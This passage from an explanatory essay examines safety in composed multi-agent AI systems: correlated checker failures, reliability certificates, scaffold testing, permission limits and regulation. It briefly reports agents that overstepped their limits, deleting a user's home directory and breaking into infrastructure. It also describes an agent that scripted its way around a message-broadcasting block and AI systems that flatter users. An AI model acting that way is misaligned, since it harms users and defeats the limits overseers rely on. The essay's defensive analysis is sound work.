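The essay also argues that slow change gives people time to respond. They could see problems as they emerged and understand them much better than anyone can today. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. By contrast, a sudden takeover by an AI system or a small group of people might leave no time to react.

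This is a reasonable objection to scenarios in which everyone keeps competing until nobody has any control, because even ruthless leaders would rather share power than lose it. But accurate advice may not be enough. Defenders of the disempowerment argument imagine an honest AI that offers to build a more powerful successor, which would help its owner beat a competitor but has only a 90% chance of being safe. The owner might accept. If each successor made a similar offer and the risks were independent, the chance that the first ten were all safe would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

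The essay also attempts the strongest version of the scenario, which its author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival parts of the world. Customers increasingly choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Some people still want truthful systems, but they start fewer AI companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Many other people treat their warnings as an attack.

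These are conjectures about how people would behave, and the disagreement is partly about timing. People learn more about a danger as it develops, but the supermarket's cost of stopping also rose a hundredfold as its trained staff left. People would have to recognise the harm while they could still manage without the system. In Critch's story, cheap goods make the harm harder to recognise, because for years almost everyone seems better off.

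## How can a composed system be tested and made safer?

Combining systems can also prevent harm. Many companies let one employee enter a payment but require another to approve it, so that neither can steal or make an expensive mistake alone. AI agents can work under the same rule. Some researchers think arrangements like this are a better way to improve safety than trying to perfect a single agent.

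### Unreliable agents in a safe system

Safety engineers can respond to human error by training or disciplining the person, or by changing the system around the person so that mistakes become rarer and do less damage. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, recommend the second approach for AI agents, because training has had mixed success at guaranteeing how models behave. They match twelve common causes of human error with similar faults in agents. For example, an agent with too much text to process may lose track of its safety instructions, much as a tired mechanic may skip a step.

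Many of the remedies that Bellay and colleagues propose lie outside the model. One agent can check another's plan for harmless-looking steps that add up to an attack. Limiting an agent to a restricted set of commands lets ordinary software check its requests. Tools also need accurate labels, because even a well-trained agent may fire a cannon if the tool that fires it is labelled "deliver pizza". Bellay and colleagues did not test these measures.

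In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build capable systems from agents that each have limited abilities, information or resources. Developers could then separate things that are dangerous together, such as planning an action and carrying it out. Suppose a company uses one agent to read invoices and propose payments, and another to compare each proposal with the company's orders. A simple program releases the money only if both approve. A forged invoice that fools the first agent still has to match a real order.

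Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a group of agents may be harder to predict than one model, although people can read the agents' messages more easily than the inside of a neural network. A coordinator with access to everything would bring back the powerful general agent that the design was supposed to avoid, so they would limit the coordinator too. They also accept that some research and planning require general ability.

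Their paper contains no experiments, and it argues that regulators could assess each component separately, which isn't enough if safe components can form an unsafe system. The case for separating duties is stronger, but it depends on the second agent catching what the first misses.

### Two checkers that miss the same things

If two checkers each miss 5% of forged invoices and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of forgeries (0.05 × 0.05) will get past both. But real checkers often fail on the same cases, so more forgeries get through than this calculation predicts.

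McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured how often two simple programs were both wrong when rating how dangerous 82,332 records of network traffic were. One program was wrong on 19.3% of the records and the other on 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, or 3.53 times as many.

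We can reasonably apply this result to the invoice checkers in two ways. We can multiply 0.25% by 3.53, or we can keep the correlation of 0.612 between the two programs' errors. The second method gives 0.05² + 0.612 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 3.2%.

| How the two checkers' mistakes are related | Forgeries that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |
| 3.53 times as many joint misses | 0.88%, or 1 in 113 |
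| Correlation of 0.612 | 3.2%, or 1 in 32 |
| Identical | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

The two methods differ because programs that are wrong about a fifth of the time can have at most about five times as many joint errors as independence predicts, while programs that are wrong 5% of the time can have up to 20 times as many. A ratio of 3.53 therefore indicates a strong link between errors in the first case and a fairly weak one in the second. The owner of real invoice checkers would have to measure how often both miss the same forgery, because neither figure predicts this.

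Some systems call in a person only when the checkers disagree, which doesn't help if both make the same mistake. McDonnell and colleagues combined two programs by accepting the more serious rating whenever they disagreed. The programs had agreed on 90.6% of the cases that this system still rated as less serious than they were. The rule explains much of that figure, because it corrects most such errors when the programs disagree, but a person reviewing only disagreements would still have missed those cases.

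The combination was still useful. Simply averaging the two programs' ratings understated the harm in 4.80% of all cases. The full system, which also sent about 7% of cases to an analyst, reduced this to 1.70%, assuming the analyst was always right. But it also raised more false alarms, and the share of exactly correct ratings fell from 80.8% to 73.6%.

### Using different models

Using two different types of model can make a composed system safer, but it can also make it less safe. When McDonnell and colleagues replaced one of their models with another type, the correlation between errors on network data fell from 0.612 to 0.518, and fewer dangerous cases got through. On hospital data, the same replacement raised the correlation from 0.283 to 0.696, and more dangerous cases got through.

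*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports tests in which one language-model agent did the first part of a retail or finance task and passed its work to a second. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. When one agent ran on a model from another company, the figure was still 79%. Much of the overlap in failures must therefore have come from something other than a shared model, such as difficult tasks or faulty work that the first agent passed on.

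Using a different model reduced the link in all six comparisons. Choosing a model from a different company did not clearly reduce it further, but the researchers tried only one model of each kind. The replacement models were also weaker than the original, which may explain part of the reduction.

Language models from different developers can share mistakes too. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent, so a company that wants independent checks should test possible pairs on its own cases.

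### A certificate for the whole system

Correlated failures make a second checker less useful, but they can make a chain more reliable when every component has to succeed. If two steps each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the chain works 90.25% of the time. If they always fail on the same tasks, it works 95% of the time.

Someone who knows only how reliable each component is can't tell which case applies. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed a certificate that gives a minimum success rate for a chain without assuming that its components fail independently. They measure how often components succeed together, then find the lowest overall success rate that fits those measurements.

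Suppose three agents each succeed on 80 of 100 tasks, and every pair succeeds together on 70. Of the 80 tasks where the first agent succeeds, the second succeeds on 70 and the third succeeds on 70. Those two groups of 70 must overlap on at least 60 tasks, so all three agents succeed on at least 60.

| What the tester uses | Success rate of the chain |
|---|---|
| Each agent's rate, assuming independence | 51.2% |
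| Each agent's rate, with no assumption | At least 40% |
| Each agent's rate and each pair's rate | At least 60% |

These rates are estimated from a sample, so the certificate includes a margin of error around each one. In one test with four agents, adding measurements of how often groups of three succeeded together raised the guaranteed minimum from 24.6% to 41.2%.

The calculation doubles in size with each added component, and the researchers tested no more than four. A system with fifty stages is out of reach for now. The certificate also applies only to the tasks, model versions and connections that the researchers measured, so upgrading one model invalidates it. This strict rule is reasonable because a component that is safe in one system can be dangerous in another. Guidance software that worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane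 5.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested mid-sized open models, so the strength of the correlation may differ for the best current ones. Their certificate also counts an agent as successful if it follows its written contract, so a system can have an excellent certificate and still cause harm if its contracts omit an important requirement.

When a company can run the whole system on realistic tasks, it can count how often the system succeeds and allow for the sample size. It then doesn't need most of this mathematics.

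### Testing the whole system

Tests of a composed system have to include the software around the models, called the scaffold. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested 15 combinations of a model and a scaffold on risky third-party add-ons. Scores for recognising and avoiding the danger ranged from 27.86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI to 80.97% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Even the best combination carried out unsafe steps in about 18% of cases. The highest- and lowest-scoring combinations differ in both model and scaffold, so comparing them doesn't show which mattered more.

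A test that counts only completed tasks can rank a less safe system higher. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro when both ran in the OpenClaw scaffold, but it did worse on the safety measures.

Testers can learn more by breaking something on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use it for one of their twelve measures of reliability. They make a tool time out or return an error, then divide the agent's success rate with these faults by its normal success rate. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% with faults scores 0.75.

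Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models one at a time and found that reliability had improved much less than ability. Connected systems can be tested the same way. For example, if Waymo had delayed its helpers' answers to a single car by ten minutes, it would probably have found the weakness that the San Francisco blackout exposed.

Reid and colleagues describe an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the earlier mistakes. A critic at the end of a chain may therefore be a poor substitute for checking the plan. Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing the final result with the user's original request, because the agents may each do their own part correctly and still produce something the user didn't ask for.

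Testers also have to decide what counts as a safe failure. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of this field, engineers often fail to specify when an agent system should stop or hand control to a person.

Simulations let testers try situations that are too dangerous or rare to test in the world, but the simulated surroundings have to react to the system, which a recording of past trading can't do. A simulation with one set of partners may miss what happens with another, as when Calvano and colleagues gave pricing programs new rivals. Any simulation will also miss reactions that its designers left out.

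### Limits on speed and permissions

Some limits have to apply to the whole group of agents. If a company allows each agent to send 50 emails an hour and runs a thousand agents, together they can send 50,000 an hour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, recommends a central monitor that enforces shared limits on things such as spending and tool use, and that can stop the system. The monitor may slow the agents down, and if it fails, the whole system can fail too.

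Limits on speed also give people time to check what the agents do. Suppose agents propose 600 payments an hour and one employee needs a minute to review each. The employee can review only 60 an hour. The company could slow the agents down, hire nine more reviewers, or send only large payments for review. If it does none of these, the employee will probably start approving payments without reading them.

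Software should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore or forget an instruction in its prompt. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer recalled a system that started several thousand sub-agents. They ran out of room for their instructions, forgot them and deleted the user's home directory. Without permission to delete those files, the agents would have done much less harm.

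Software restrictions can have gaps too. Another developer in the same study described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a block on broadcasting messages. These accounts are recollections, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. There is some evidence that limits work. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was much less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran with OpenAI's usual instructions and scaffold, although that result doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the software.

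### Records and shared rules

When something goes wrong, a good record can help engineers find the cause. *AgentTriage* (2026) presents a program that reconstructs security failures from agents' records. In 120 cases that people had already examined, it picked the correct source event 96.7% of the time, but it was less accurate at identifying which layer of protection had been weak.

Such a program is most useful when there is a source event to find. In the San Francisco blackout, each car's record would show a normal request and a long wait. Someone would have to combine the records to see how many requests arrived together, which explains the wait. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording what each agent inferred from a message, because a correct message can still lead to a wrong assumption.

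In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain words without naming a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the agents had been required to use a form, the booking agent would have seen the empty boxes and known to ask. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed about a third of failures in groups of agents to poor coordination of this general kind.

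Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested whether shared rules can do more for a group than a stronger model. In one puzzle, 16 cards each gave a clue to which of 12 answers was correct. Several agents each saw a few cards and wrote down the clues. A program checked each note against its card and put the correct notes in a shared table, which another agent used to choose an answer.

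| How the agents divided the cards | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three agents with two cards each | 26% |
| Three agents with four cards each | 96% |
| Four agents with four different cards each | 100% |

With these rules, a small model did 58 percentage points better than a much larger one that made the same number of attempts without them. The larger model could reason better, but it didn't receive all the clues.

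Rules worked only if something could check whether they were followed. In another test by Han, some reports contained errors, and checking only their format let false reports through. Checking them against the original evidence improved accuracy by 50 percentage points. In a simulation of agents that had a reason to lie, penalties were useless when an inspector couldn't recognise a lie.

Han designed each task with a particular weakness for a rule to repair, so the tasks are good evidence of how rules help but poor evidence of how much they would help elsewhere. A rule's advantage also disappeared when a stronger model could do the same work without it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had rules, but nobody enforced them.

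### Who can act

Most of these measures require authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute distinguish three settings by the extent to which the agents are under common control.

| Setting | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation can change, test or stop the whole system | Waymo's cars and helpers |
| Several organisations follow agreed rules | Each controls its own agents, and the shared rules bind them all | Trading firms on an exchange |
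| Agents meet on the open internet | Each owner can protect itself, but nobody controls the whole | A personal assistant dealing with a stranger's agent |

In the first setting, a company can use every measure described so far. In the second, it can't inspect or switch off another member's agents, so it depends on the rules and on whoever enforces them. For example, the Chicago exchange could pause trading in the E-mini for everyone, but no trading firm could.

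On the open internet, owners have to distrust unknown agents and check every exchange. Groups of owners can adopt standards and build shared services, such as registers of agents' identities, but nobody has to join.

Companies can easily mistake the second or third setting for the first. A shop may think its customer-service agent deals only with people. Once a customer sends their own agent, the combined system includes software the shop has never tested and can't stop. Franco and Gershenson suspect unsafe combinations will become common when agents that passed different safety checks meet. A monitor that read everything the agents received would make the problem easier, but their owners are unlikely to share it all.

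In mid-2026, few of the insurers, online marketplaces and other firms that Reid and colleagues consulted were deliberately connecting agents from different parts of their business. Most agents that dealt with the public had narrow jobs and strict limits. The consultation was selective, but it suggests that companies were at an early stage and that many can still choose which setting they enter.

### What the law requires

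More than 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report 2026, which assesses evidence and imposes no legal duties. According to Reid and colleagues, the report warns that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail, and that interactions between agents add risks. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that it also lists correlated failure among agents that share an underlying model as a known concern.

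The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring companies to consider interactions. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults, including those that arise when they interact with other systems. A company that sells a high-risk system must also document how the system interacts with other AI systems. However, the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not setting shop prices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

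Hyland and colleagues point out that the Act's heaviest duties fall on broad general-purpose models, and they hope this will encourage companies to use safer specialised ones. But if the law applies to each model separately, it may not cover abilities that several specialised models have together, even if those abilities would worry a regulator in a single general model.

Responsibility is clearest when one company sells or runs the whole system. Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent have an identifiable person or organisation that answers for its actions. This would help trace an agent that breaks a rule, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible when every agent follows its own rules and the harm comes from how they react to one another.

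If the pricing programs of competing petrol stations, for example, keep prices high without any agreement, the stations' owners may have broken no competition law. The owners can't simply agree on how their programs should respond to each other, since that could itself amount to a cartel. A regulator could test the programs together, but only if it had the authority to demand access to them.
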